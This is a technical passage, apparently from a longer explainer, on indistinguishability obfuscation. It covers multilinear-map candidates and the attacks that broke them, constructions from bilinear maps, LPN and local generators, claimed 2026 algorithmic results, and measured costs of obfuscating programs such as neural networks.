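The user runs both programs and tests whether the difference between their results is zero. On a real input, the difference is zero when the main program's matrices multiply to the identity. On a mixed input, the multipliers don't match, so the difference is almost never zero. With these safeguards, the matrices for a single AND gate grow to 31 by 31, and the program becomes 15,500 encoded numbers.

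### Extending the method to all circuits

Deep circuits would need far too many steps, so Garg and colleagues use fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), much as later compute-and-compare obfuscators do. The owner of a circuit C, which could be a neural network with its weights, encrypts the circuit's description under two separate keys. The user runs both encrypted copies on an input x and gets two encryptions of C(x). A small obfuscated program then decrypts the first.

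If this small program decrypted any ciphertext it was given, the user could submit the encryption of C itself. The user must therefore also supply a record of every intermediate value in the two encrypted computations. The program can check all the gates in this record at once, so a shallow circuit is enough for this check, as it is for decryption.

The second key makes the security proof possible. Suppose C₀ and C₁ have the same size and compute the same function, and the owner has obfuscated C₀. The proof turns this into an obfuscation of C₁ without any change that an attacker could notice:

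1. Replace the second encrypted copy of C₀ with C₁. The small program doesn't contain the second decryption key, so the encryption hides the change.
2. Make the small program decrypt the second result instead of the first. Both results always agree, so the program's behaviour stays the same and iO for shallow circuits hides the change.
3. Replace the first encrypted copy with C₁, since the first key is now unused.
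4. Switch the small program back to the first key.

This part of the proof is rigorous if the obfuscator for shallow circuits is secure. To argue that it is, Garg and colleagues had to introduce a new assumption, which comes close to stating that attackers cannot distinguish their encodings of equivalent programs. They proved this assumption only in an idealised model that limits attackers to certain matrix operations, and acknowledged that the argument was partly heuristic. They also expected the construction to be too slow for most practical uses.

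### Three multilinear maps

Garg, Gentry and Halevi (2013) built the first candidate map, known as GGH13, from ideal lattices, grids of points that arise from polynomial arithmetic. The owner chooses a small secret polynomial g and a random secret z, and works modulo a large number q. The encoding of a value α at level i is (α + rg)/zⁱ, where r is small and random. The top level is k, and the public zero-test value is hzᵏ/g, where h is another fairly small secret. Multiplying this by a top-level encoding of zero, rg/zᵏ, leaves r × h, which is small. For example, with ordinary numbers in place of polynomials and q = 10,007, g = 7, h = 5 and r = 3, an encoding of 0 gives 15, while an encoding of 1 gives 22 × 5/7, which is 5,734 modulo 10,007.

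CLT13, by Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi, uses integers modulo N, the product of many secret primes. Each encoding contains a separate value for each prime, disguised much as in GGH13. The zero test sums a contribution from every prime, and the sum is small compared with N only if all the values are zero. Halevi's *Survey of Recent Attacks* (2015) describes GGH13 and CLT13 as encryption schemes that publish a "defective secret key", which can be used to test for zero but not to decrypt.

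Gentry, Gorbunov and Halevi proposed the third map, GGH15, in *Graph-Induced Multilinear Maps from Lattices*. It assigns a random matrix Aᵤ to each vertex u of a directed graph. The owner encodes a small secret matrix S on the path from u to v as a small matrix D such that DAᵤ ≈ AᵥS. Users can multiply encodings only if their paths join end to end, which suits the fixed order of a branching program. To test whether the final encoding encodes zero, users multiply it by the matrix at the start of its path and check whether the result is small. Compute-and-compare obfuscators use relations of the same kind and are secure under the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, but Gentry and colleagues could not prove their general map secure under LWE.

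### What a zero test gives away

In the GGH13 example, the zero test returns 15, which equals r × h, when it should ideally reveal only that the value is zero. This equation holds in ordinary arithmetic, without the modulus q. Halevi explains that this helps an attacker because any solution is enough, whereas working modulo q would require finding small solutions, which is a hard lattice problem.

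If a scheme publishes an encoding of zero below the top level, an attacker can multiply it by other encodings to get many top-level encodings of zero. For example, if two of the other encodings have numerators 4 and 7, and the remaining factors, which are the same in both products, multiply to 15, the zero tests return 60 and 105. Dividing both results by their greatest common divisor, 15, gives 4 and 7. This "zeroizing" attack ruled out GGH13 for several uses but didn't break every scheme based on it.

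In CLT13, each test returns a sum over all the secret primes, so a common divisor doesn't separate them. Cheon, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Multilinear Map over the Integers*, found a way to do so. They take two encodings, v and v′, and multiply each by many encodings of zero and many other encodings. The test results fill two tables, Y and Y′, which factor as

Y = UVW and Y′ = UV′W.

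Y and Y′ have the same U and W. V and V′ are diagonal and contain the hidden values of v and v′, with one entry for each prime. The attacker knows only Y and Y′ but can compute Y⁻¹Y′, which equals W⁻¹(V⁻¹V′)W, so its eigenvalues are the ratios between the hidden values.

Each ratio reveals a prime. Let N = 101 × 103, and suppose v contains 2 for the prime 101 and 5 for 103, while v′ contains 3 and 4. The ratio for 101 is 3/2, so 2v′ − 3v is divisible by 101. It isn't divisible by 103, because 2 × 4 − 3 × 5 is −7. The greatest common divisor of 2v′ − 3v and N is therefore 101. Repeating this for each ratio factors N and exposes all the secrets.

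The attack broke CLT13 wherever low-level encodings of zero were public, including in the proposed key exchange among many parties. It didn't work on the 2013 obfuscator, which publishes no such encodings. One proposed repair used pairs of products whose difference encoded zero, but Halevi reports that the same attack works on these with tables of twice the dimension. *New Multilinear Maps over the Integers* (Coron, Lepoint and Tibouchi, 2015) then redesigned the zero test so that its result no longer depended linearly on the encoding. *Cryptanalysis of the New CLT Multilinear Map over the Integers* (Cheon, Fouque and colleagues, 2016) broke that version too.

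### Breaking the obfuscators

Users of an obfuscated program can still obtain top-level encodings of zero, because each real input that passes the zero test produces one. For a while, the structure of branching programs made these encodings hard to exploit. The attack on CLT13 requires products whose parts the attacker can vary independently, but changing one input bit usually changes matrices throughout the program.

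Miles, Sahai and Zhandry (2016), in *Annihilation attacks for multilinear maps*, avoid this problem for obfuscators based on GGH13. They choose two equivalent programs and run an obfuscated version of one of them on several inputs that pass the zero test. Each test result is the sum of a main part, which depends on the program's matrices, and a multiple of the secret g. They then look for a polynomial that is always zero on the main parts for one program but not for the other.

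For example, let g = 7 and suppose the main parts are 2, 4 and 8 for the first program and 2, 4 and 9 for the second. The product of the outer two equals the square of the middle one in the first program but not in the second. The obfuscator adds multiples of 7 to these numbers, so the attacker might see 9, 11 and 22 for the first program and 9, 11 and 23 for the second. The first set gives 9 × 22 − 11² = 77, which is a multiple of 7, and the second gives 9 × 23 − 11² = 86, which is not. An attacker who doesn't know g can repeat this on other inputs and look for a common factor.

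This was the first polynomial-time attack on iO candidates that used GGH13, and it broke several of them. One was Brakerski and Rothblum's obfuscator, which has a virtual black-box (VBB) proof in a model where the zero test returns only yes or no. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the real scheme, whose zero test also returns a number that depends on the secrets.

The random numbers on the diagonals of the 2013 candidate's matrices protected it from the attack at first. Chen, Gentry and Halevi then extended the attack to this candidate by using the multipliers that the obfuscator had added to stop users from mixing inputs.

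Candidates that used CLT13 withstood this attack, but another soon followed. In *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13*, Coron, Lee and colleagues start with a program that reads its input bits forwards and then backwards and always returns zero. An identity for matrix products lets them group the two steps that read the same bit. The result then splits into three parts, which depend respectively on the early bits, one middle bit and the later bits. Changing the middle bit gives two tables like Y and Y′ that reveal the secret primes. The attack factored N in all their tests.

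An extension of an earlier attack works on programs with almost any structure and function. It breaks nearly all obfuscators built on CLT13 whose branching programs read one input bit per step, including the 2013 candidate. The attacker recovers the whole branching program except for Kilian's random matrices.

Obfuscators based on GGH15 had similar problems. In 2018, Chen, Vaikuntanathan and Wee broke one for programs that read each input bit only once. They arranged test results in a table, with a row for each choice of the first part of the input and a column for each choice of the rest. The table's rank can differ between equivalent programs, which lets an attacker tell their obfuscated versions apart. They also proposed a candidate that resisted this attack, but in 2019 Cheon, Cho and colleagues broke it at its most efficient settings by measuring the variance of the test results. The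 same method worked on another GGH15 obfuscator, even at settings covered by its security proof, which used a model that allows only algebraic attacks.

Compute-and-compare obfuscators survived. The attacks need successful zero tests, and someone who can't find an accepted input doesn't get any.

### Later models and newer candidates

Miles, Sahai and Zhandry also proposed a more realistic model, in which the attacker receives the number that the zero test returns. Two groups, one including all three of them, then proved new GGH13 obfuscators secure in this model. But in 2018, Alice Pellet-Mary showed that a quantum computer could recover one of GGH13's secrets and use it to mix inputs in one of these obfuscators. This attack is weaker than the earlier breaks because large quantum computers don't yet exist, but it again relied on something the model left out.

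Some researchers still build iO from multilinear maps. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs* (2025) starts from a function whose outputs look random on random inputs and also let anyone add and multiply the hidden keys. Montgomery and Patranabis prove, without an idealised model, that such a function is enough to build iO. Their assumptions, unlike those of the 2013 candidate, don't depend on the program being obfuscated.

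The function itself still has to be constructed, and Montgomery and Patranabis build restricted versions of it from multilinear maps. Ma and Zhandry published one of these maps in 2018, and Montgomery and Patranabis believe nobody has broken it. The main uncertainty left by their proof is therefore whether the map is secure. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) instead uses matrix products and a new variant of LWE, and argues that this variant avoids a known rank attack.

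## How is indistinguishability obfuscation built from standard assumptions?

Attacks broke most obfuscators that relied on multilinear maps of high degree. Bilinear maps, which have degree two and which cryptographers have used since about 2000, survived. To get from bilinear maps to indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), cryptographers first build functional encryption (FE), in which the holder of a key for a function f can compute f(x) from an encryption of x but learns nothing more about x.

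### Extending the input one bit at a time

In 2015, Ananth and Jain, and independently Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, showed how to turn a strong enough form of FE into iO. To obfuscate a circuit C with n input bits, the owner sets up n + 1 separate FE schemes and publishes one function key for each. The owner also publishes a single ciphertext, which contains C and an empty string. If n = 3, a user who wants C(101) proceeds as follows:

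1. Key 0 decrypts the published ciphertext into two new ciphertexts, which contain C with the string 0 and C with the string 1. The user keeps the second.
2. Key 1 turns that into ciphertexts for 10 and 11, and the user keeps the first.
3. Key 2 turns that into ciphertexts for 100 and 101, and the user keeps the second.
4. Key 3 runs C on the completed string and returns C(101).

The possible ciphertexts form a tree with 2^n leaves, but the file contains only the root and the n + 1 keys. The user generates the rest of one path as needed.

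The function behind each key has to run the encryption algorithm of the next scheme. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, identifies this repeated encryption as the inefficient part of the method. It could even make the file exponentially large. If encrypting a message for a function of size s took s steps, each function would be at least twice as large as the next, because it produces two ciphertexts for the next key. The first function would then be about 2^n times as large as the last.

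The transformation therefore needs compact FE, in which encryption time grows more slowly than the function's size s. For example, if encryption time grows as K × s^0.9, where K depends on the security parameter and the message length, no function in the chain is larger than the greater of (2K)^10 and the size of the last function.

### Starting from slightly less than a full table

Cryptographers could already build functional encryption (FE) for functions with one output bit from the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, and the computation needed to encrypt hardly depended on the size of the function. But a function with m output bits needed m ciphertexts, so the scheme wasn't compact.

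Lin, Pass, Seth and Telang filled this gap in 2016 with a very weak obfuscator called XiO. It may take as long as writing out the circuit's full table of 2^n outputs, but the file it produces must be slightly smaller than the table. The file's size is at most 2^(n(1−ε)) times a polynomial in λ and the size of the circuit, for some constant ε > 0. With n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 262,000, compared with about 1,050,000 entries in the full table.

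To encrypt x for a function f with m output bits, the owner writes a small circuit that takes a number i and returns a one-bit FE ciphertext of the pair (x, i). The circuit's full truth table is the list of m ciphertexts that made the old scheme too large. XiO obfuscates the circuit into a form shorter than this table. The recipient runs the obfuscated circuit on every i, which is feasible because there are only m values, and decrypts each result to get bit i of f(x). A further step, also based on LWE, addresses XiO's running time.

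vitalik describes most later work on this route as a search for ways to build XiO. The best-known construction from standard assumptions takes a different route to compact FE.

### How Jain, Lin and Sahai reached degree two

A bilinear map takes g₁^a and g₂^b and returns g₃^(ab), where the g's belong to groups in which finding an exponent is hard. Anyone can therefore multiply two hidden numbers and add up many of these products, but can't multiply the results again. The user can recognise a final result of 0 or 1 by comparing it with g₃^0 and g₃^1. Cryptographers had used these maps to build compact FE for functions of degree two.

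To handle larger functions, an FE key can compute a scrambled record of the calculation, which reveals nothing about x except f(x). Each bit of this record depends on only a few bits of x and of a long random string. Encrypting the whole random string would make the ciphertext as long as the calculation, so the owner encrypts a short seed and the key expands it with a pseudorandom generator. The generator must then also have degree two, and cryptanalysts had broken several proposed generators that simple.

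Jain, Lin and Sahai built indistinguishability obfuscation from standard assumptions in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (released in 2020, presented at a conference in 2021). They start with a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on at most a constant number d of seed bits. Known candidates need d to be at least 5, which is too high for a bilinear map. To lower the degree of the computation, they publish the seed in disguised form.

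Suppose three seed bits are all 1 and one output bit is their product. The owner picks a secret number s = 10, works modulo 97, and disguises each seed bit σ as b = as + σ. With a = 3, 5 and 8, the published values are b = 31, 51 and 81. Since σ = b − as, the output bit is

(31 − 3s)(51 − 5s)(81 − 8s) = 21 + 40s + 90s² + 74s³ modulo 97.

Anyone can work out the coefficients 21, 40, 90 and 74, and at s = 10 the formula equals 1, as it should. The formula has degree three in s, but if the owner encrypts both s and s² as hidden numbers, s³ is the product of two hidden numbers, so the formula has degree two in the hidden numbers. In the real construction, s is a list of ℓ numbers, and the owner encrypts all products of up to about d/2 of them. The list of products stays short because ℓ is much smaller than the number of seed bits.

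Without added errors, anyone could easily remove the disguise by solving the equations for s. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the assumption that solving them becomes hard if a few equations, chosen at random, contain an arbitrary error. But if the first equation contains an error of 40, the formula treats a first seed bit of 1 as 41, and every output that depends on that bit may be wrong.

The owner knows which outputs are wrong and encrypts the corrections, most of which are zero. The user has to unpack the corrections with a formula of degree two, so Jain, Lin and Sahai arrange them in square tables rather than listing the positions of the nonzero ones. A 100 × 100 table with five nonzero entries is the product of a 100 × 5 table and a 5 × 100 table. The two smaller tables contain 1,000 numbers instead of 10,000, and each correction is a sum of five products of two hidden numbers.

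### The assumptions

The 2021 proof relies on four assumptions. A year later, Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced one and removed another, LWE, which they had used to extend the construction to general circuits. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) then replaced the local generator. In the table, a, b and c are random exponents, A is a public random matrix, s is a secret list and u is uniformly random.

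| Assumption in 2021 | What no efficient attacker can tell apart | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH) | g^(ab) and a random element g^c, even for someone who knows g, g^a and g^b, in either input group of the bilinear map | Replaced in 2022 by the Decision Linear assumption |
| LPN over a large field | (A, sA + e) and (A, u) modulo a large prime, where each entry of e is random with probability ℓ^−δ and otherwise zero | Still needed |
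| Local pseudorandom generator | G(σ) and a random string of n^(1+τ) bits, where σ is a random n-bit seed and each output bit depends on at most d seed bits | Replaced in 2025 by sparse LPN |
| LWE | (A, sA + e) and (A, u) modulo a large prime, where every entry of e is small | Removed in 2022 |

The constants δ and τ can be as small as the designer likes, as long as they are positive.

The Decision Linear assumption is that, given g, g^x, g^y, g^(xa) and g^(yb), nobody can efficiently distinguish g^(a+b) from a random element. Unlike ordinary Diffie–Hellman, it can hold even when both inputs of the bilinear map come from the same group. Sparse LPN is a version of LPN over bits in which each equation involves only a few of the secret bits.

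LPN over a large field is the only assumption that appears unchanged in all three constructions. Cryptographers had used it before for other purposes, but it lacks the strong support that LWE has from proofs that breaking LWE is at least as hard as solving the hardest cases of certain lattice problems.

### Why the proofs need subexponential hardness

The security proof for the transformation from FE shows that obfuscations of two equivalent circuits look alike by changing C₀ to C₁ at one leaf of the tree at a time. Both circuits give the same output at each leaf, so the security of FE hides each change. But an attacker might gain a little at each of the 2^n leaves, so the gain per leaf has to be well below 2^−n. Ordinary security isn't enough, because it only guarantees a gain smaller than every inverse polynomial.

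Under the stronger assumption of subexponential hardness, there is a constant ε > 0 such that an attacker who runs for 2^(k^ε) steps gains at most 2^(−k^ε), where k is the security parameter of the FE scheme. The owner can raise k until the total gain is negligible. For a circuit with 1,000 input bits and a total gain of at most 2^−100, k^ε must be at least 1,100. If ε = 1/2, k is about 1.2 million. If ε = 0.1, k is about 2.6 × 10^30, which is still polynomial in the input length but too large to use in practice.

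Jain, Lin and Sahai need only polynomial hardness for the FE scheme, so the loss comes from the final step, from FE to iO, where it is hard to avoid. iO guarantees that the obfuscations of two circuits are indistinguishable only if the circuits are equivalent, so a security proof must use their equivalence. Since equivalence is hard to check in general, the obvious way to do this is to go through all 2^n inputs.

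A weaker goal is to protect only pairs of programs that have a short proof of equivalence. N1 and N2 are such a pair in exact arithmetic, since a few lines of algebra show they always agree. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of obfuscator for Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length. It covers pairs whose equivalence has a proof in Cook's Theory PV, a formal system for reasoning about polynomial-time computation. Earlier constructions needed subexponentially hard iO for circuits, but this one needs only polynomially hard iO and other standard assumptions.

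The paper's main technique changes a randomised program on all its inputs at once. It uses function secret sharing, which splits a function into parts, none of which reveals it alone. The paper also replaces iO with a variant whose security claim an efficient referee can test. But the method starts from an obfuscator for circuits, so it doesn't show how to build one from the assumptions in the table using only polynomial hardness.

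### Quantum computers and lattice-only candidates

Bilinear maps use elliptic curves, on which ordinary computers cannot efficiently find a from g^a. A large quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which would break both SXDH and the Decision Linear assumption and let an attacker read the numbers that the FE ciphertexts hide in exponents. This matters for a model distributed today, because a recipient can keep the obfuscated file until such a machine exists.

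Other researchers have tried to build iO from lattices alone, because the best known quantum attacks on general lattice problems are still very slow. Brakerski, Döttling, Garg and Malavolta proposed a candidate in 2020, and Gay and Pass proposed another in 2021. Both aim for XiO. The owner publishes an encryption of the circuit, and the user applies fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to compute an encryption of the circuit's full output table. A short hint from the owner then lets the user decrypt the table and nothing else. Because each ciphertext holds many outputs, the hint and the encrypted circuit are together smaller than the table.

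These schemes assume a form of circular security, meaning that encryption stays secure even when an attacker sees keys encrypted under each other, such as key 1 under key 2 and key 2 under key 1. Many cryptographers accept simple versions of this assumption because FHE without a depth limit relies on them. The obfuscation schemes need a stronger version because the attacker also sees the hints.

In Gay and Pass's version, an attacker chooses a function f of the encrypted message m and, if they already know f(m), receives r\* − r_f. r_f is the randomness inside the computed encryption of f(m), and r\* is the randomness of a fresh encryption of zero. r\* is meant to mask everything except f(m), but r_f depends on both f and the circuit that computes it. In 2021, Hopkins, Jain and Lin found circuits for which the masked value reveals too much, which disproved the assumption for the encryption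 scheme Gay and Pass had proposed. They also found a counterexample to a related assumption by Wee and Wichs.

Neither counterexample broke an obfuscator, because the attacker can't choose the circuits that the obfuscators use. The counterexamples did show that simple circular security is not good evidence for the stronger kind. In 2023, Jain, Lin, Lou and Sahai broke an assumption behind another lattice-based proposal with a polynomial-time attack.

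Hsieh, Jain and Lin responded in 2025 with an assumption called circular security with random opening, whose hints are designed to look random and reveal nothing obvious about the errors. Because some versions of evasive LWE, the assumption behind Diamond iO, have been attacked, Suegami raises the possibility of using circular security with random opening instead. This assumption is too new to be trusted as much as plain LWE.

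### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. ETH concerns 3SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. It states that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(cn) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent disproof. An internal Claude model found it without human input, and it has a machine-checked version in the proof language Lean.

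The new algorithms take 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than any fixed power of n below 1, such as n^0.99. An older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is therefore still plausible. It is equivalent to the claim that 3SAT has no algorithm running in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0.

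None of the iO constructions assumes ETH, but the new algorithms apply to the local generator. Each output bit constrains at most d seed bits, so finding a seed that produces a given string is a satisfiability problem with n variables. The generator therefore can't be 2^(cn)-hard to break for any constant c > 0.

It never was, because a simpler attack was already faster. Take a generator with d = 5 and τ = 0.2 that expands a million seed bits to 15.8 million output bits. If an attacker picks a random 51% of the seed, or 510,000 bits, about 547,000 outputs depend on those bits alone. The attacker can try all 2^510,000 settings of those bits and check whether any produces the right outputs. A random string would almost never match any setting. As the seed length n grows, the attack needs a smaller and smaller share of the seed, and its running time is about 2^(n^0.95).

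The other assumptions from 2021 were in the same position:

- **LPN.** An attacker can pick ℓ equations and hope that none contains an error, which takes about 2^(ℓ^(1−δ)) attempts.
- **LWE.** The 2021 construction uses very small errors compared with the modulus, with a ratio of 2^(k^ε) in dimension k. Standard lattice methods then take roughly 2^(k^(1−ε)) steps.
- **Bilinear maps.** The map itself carries an exponent problem on the curve into a finite field, where older algorithms take roughly 2^(λ^(1/3)) steps for λ-bit numbers on the usual curves.

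All these attacks are faster than 2^(cn), but they are compatible with iO, which needs only hardness of the form 2^(n^ε) for some constant ε > 0 that may be very small. An algorithm whose exponent is close to n is too slow to violate that assumption.

The practical effect is even smaller. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

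A classical attack on LWE from September 2026 calls for similar caution. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps for certain error and modulus sizes. The ln ln n term grows very slowly and is only about 2.6 when n is a million. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) treats hardness against all 2^(o(n))-time algorithms and against 2^(O(n^β))-time algorithms, for a constant β below 1, as separate assumptions. Hu's algorithm rules out the first assumption for the settings it covers, but not the second.

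### Attacks on structured lattices

Plain LWE uses a random matrix with no pattern. Ring-LWE saves space by multiplying polynomials modulo x^d + 1, where d is a power of two. With d = 4, multiplying by 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ equals multiplying by the matrix with columns (1, 2, 3, 4), (−4, 1, 2, 3), (−3, −4, 1, 2) and (−2, −3, −4, 1), so four numbers determine all sixteen entries. Module-LWE lies between the two and combines k such blocks, where k is called the rank (*Beyond LWE*, 2026).

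This structure helps attackers who use the new satisfiability methods. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under his prompting. It encodes Ring-LWE as a network of simple constraints and applies the theorem behind the ETH result. Fast polynomial multiplication keeps the network's size roughly proportional to n, whereas writing out an unstructured matrix would take about n² entries and cancel the gain. If the secret is made of bits and the errors fall within a narrow enough range, the attack takes slightly less than exponential time. Its exponent is again close to n, so it does not rule out 2^(n^ε) hardness.

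Anthropic's quantum algorithm of 30 November 2026 is much faster asymptotically. It applies to module lattices over rings like the one above, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it takes n^(O(log n)) steps for fixed rank, where n is the degree of the ring. This quasi-polynomial running time eventually falls below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, so the affected problems lack the subexponential quantum hardness that an iO proof would need.

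The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US lattice standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only at extremely large ring degrees, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

The 2021 iO construction used LWE only in its unstructured form, and its two successors use no lattices. All three were already insecure against quantum computers because they rely on bilinear maps. The result matters more for lattice-only candidates. Their designers can state them with unstructured LWE, but switching to Ring-LWE to save time and space may remove the quantum resistance that was the reason for using lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on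 generic LWE, which needs larger keys.

The episode made unstructured lattices look more secure. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on them, or in classical attacks on mainstream systems of either kind, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. Some of Anthropic's other results also strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that the attack does not weaken them, though she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. A failed search for attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. This search also concerned plain LWE, so it offers little reassurance about the extra hints in lattice-only obfuscation.

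### Elliptic curves

kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum followed the ETH result with a subexponential classical algorithm for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. This changes little for iO built from bilinear maps, because the finite-field attack on the curves usually used for those maps was already subexponential.

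Anthropic and OpenAI have also found undisclosed weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), the companies say these do not affect the US post-quantum standards, but they have not named the affected algorithms. One cryptographer infers from the National Security Agency's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than expected. The security firm Bitsight reads the same advice as a list of systems to check. If the cryptographer is right, SXDH and the Decision Linear assumption need re-examining. Larger curves might restore security, but a polynomial-time attack that also worked on the curves used for bilinear maps would break all three constructions on ordinary computers.

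## What would it cost to obfuscate a neural network?

In theory, the construction from standard assumptions can already obfuscate a neural network, but running the obfuscated network would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, according to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026). Researchers have measured running times only for other designs, and on programs much smaller than a useful network.

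### Measured times and sizes

*Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described the first working version of a general obfuscator, which used a multilinear map. The most complex program it could handle checked a 16-bit password using 15 AND gates. Testing one guess took 11 minutes on up to 32 processor cores, according to the table of results, though the paper's conclusion gives 3.3 hours. The obfuscated file took up 31 GB, whereas a table of the function's 65,536 answers would fit in 8 kilobytes and hide the program's workings perfectly.

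Apon and colleagues also published an obfuscated 14-bit password check as a challenge. Daniel Bernstein and three other cryptographers found the password in about 17.5 minutes with 22 machines, by speeding up the program and trying all 16,384 inputs. They didn't need to break the obfuscation, because queries alone are enough to find such a short password.

Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova (2017), in *5Gen-C*, hid the key of a pseudorandom function and left the rest of the circuit public. A neural network could similarly have a public architecture and hidden weights. Their largest program had 62,227 gates but took only 12 input bits, so a table of its outputs would have taken up 6 KB, compared with 120 GB for the obfuscated file. When they doubled the length of the key, they could still obfuscate the program, but running it exhausted a machine's 2 TB of memory.

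The main limit on this design is how many encoded values the program has to multiply together. Carmer and colleagues could handle 33 but not 161. The design needs at least one encoded value for each input, so a 784-pixel image read one pixel at a time would need at least 784.

Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, obfuscated a program with 80 input bits, too many to list every input and its output in a table. The program can check whether the input contains any of 100 secret phrases. To make this feasible, they left out the random multipliers that stop users from mixing inputs, so the obfuscation is secure only for programs that read each part of the input once. The program has about 100 internal states, so it can store less than 7 bits about what it has read. A neural network's hidden layer has to carry far more. Halevi and colleagues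 doubted their scheme could scale much further.

Obfuscators that handle only one narrow class of functions are faster. *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE* reports that a desktop computer obfuscated a program matching a 32-bit pattern with wildcards in 7 minutes, at 53 bits of security, and ran the obfuscated program in 43 milliseconds.

The newest measurements come from Diamond iO, a lattice-based design by a team at the Ethereum Foundation. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit with it can take more than 6 hours, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* in the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter.

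| Source | Program | Input bits | File size | Time to obfuscate | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apon and colleagues | Password check | 16 | 31 GB | 6.5 hours | 11 minutes |
| Carmer and colleagues | Pseudorandom function | 12 | 120 GB | 3.7 hours | 67 minutes |
| Halevi and colleagues | Phrase search | 80 | 9 TB | 23 days | Under 25 minutes |
| *Implementing Conjunction Obfuscation under Entropic Ring LWE* | Pattern with wildcards | 64 | Not given | 6.7 hours | 2.5 seconds |
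| Zero Knowledge | Diamond iO, small circuit | 4 | 50 GB | Over 6 hours | Not given |

A 4-bit circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and the Diamond iO prototype implemented only part of its design. Suegami told a workshop in 2025 that the prototype hid a built-in key instead of an entire circuit, that one of its main steps supported only linear operations, and that its parameters might be too small to be secure.

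PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind the project, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 in its *Machina iO* roadmap. In another version of the roadmap, PSE would also count a concrete estimate of the hardware and time required. PSE's list of posts, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, includes no 64-bit result, though its latest entry is from May 2026. Buterin still described Diamond iO as infeasible in late July, so the project had probably not reached 64 bits by then.

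### How many input bits a network needs

Even the 64-bit target would be far too small for the inputs of most networks. That is enough for a black-and-white image of 8 × 8 pixels or a prompt of three tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, with 28 × 28 pixels of 8 bits each, has 6,272 bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from the same vocabulary has about 17,000 bits, at 17 bits per token.

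Longer inputs also require larger parameters to satisfy the security proof. In *MachinaIO*, the project's proposal, Sora and Enrico explain that some of Diamond iO's parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^L, where L is the number of input bits. Following the proof would therefore be infeasible for a 1,000-token prompt. Sora and Enrico plan to set this problem aside until they build a production system, because using smaller parameters than the proof requires doesn't necessarily make an attack possible.

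The standard way to build obfuscation from functional encryption (FE) has a milder version of the same problem. If the constant ε in its hardness assumption is 1/2, a 17,000-bit prompt requires an FE security parameter of about 290 million.

### How Diamond iO works

Diamond iO uses matrix multiplication in place of the standard approach's repeated encryption. The user runs the hidden program under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and the obfuscated file lets the user decrypt the result only after running the correct circuit.

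The design depends on a way of encoding bits so that each encoding is tied to a particular place in a circuit. Every wire has a public matrix B, and the encoding of a bit m on that wire is

s(B − mG) + e,

where s is secret, G is a fixed public matrix and e is a small error. Anyone with encodings of two bits can compute an encoding of their sum. They can also compute an encoding of the product, as long as they know one of the bits.

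Here is an example using ordinary numbers modulo 97, with G = 1 and no errors. Let s = 10, let the public values of two wires be 7 and 5, and let both bits be 1. The encodings are 10 × (7 − 1) = 60 and 10 × (5 − 1) = 40. To multiply the bits, the user multiplies the first encoding by the second bit, multiplies the second encoding by 7, and adds the results. This gives 60 + 280 = 340, which is 49 modulo 97. The product wire has the public value 7 × 5 = 35, so the correct encoding of 1 on that wire is 10 × (35 − 1) = 340, which is also 49 modulo 97.

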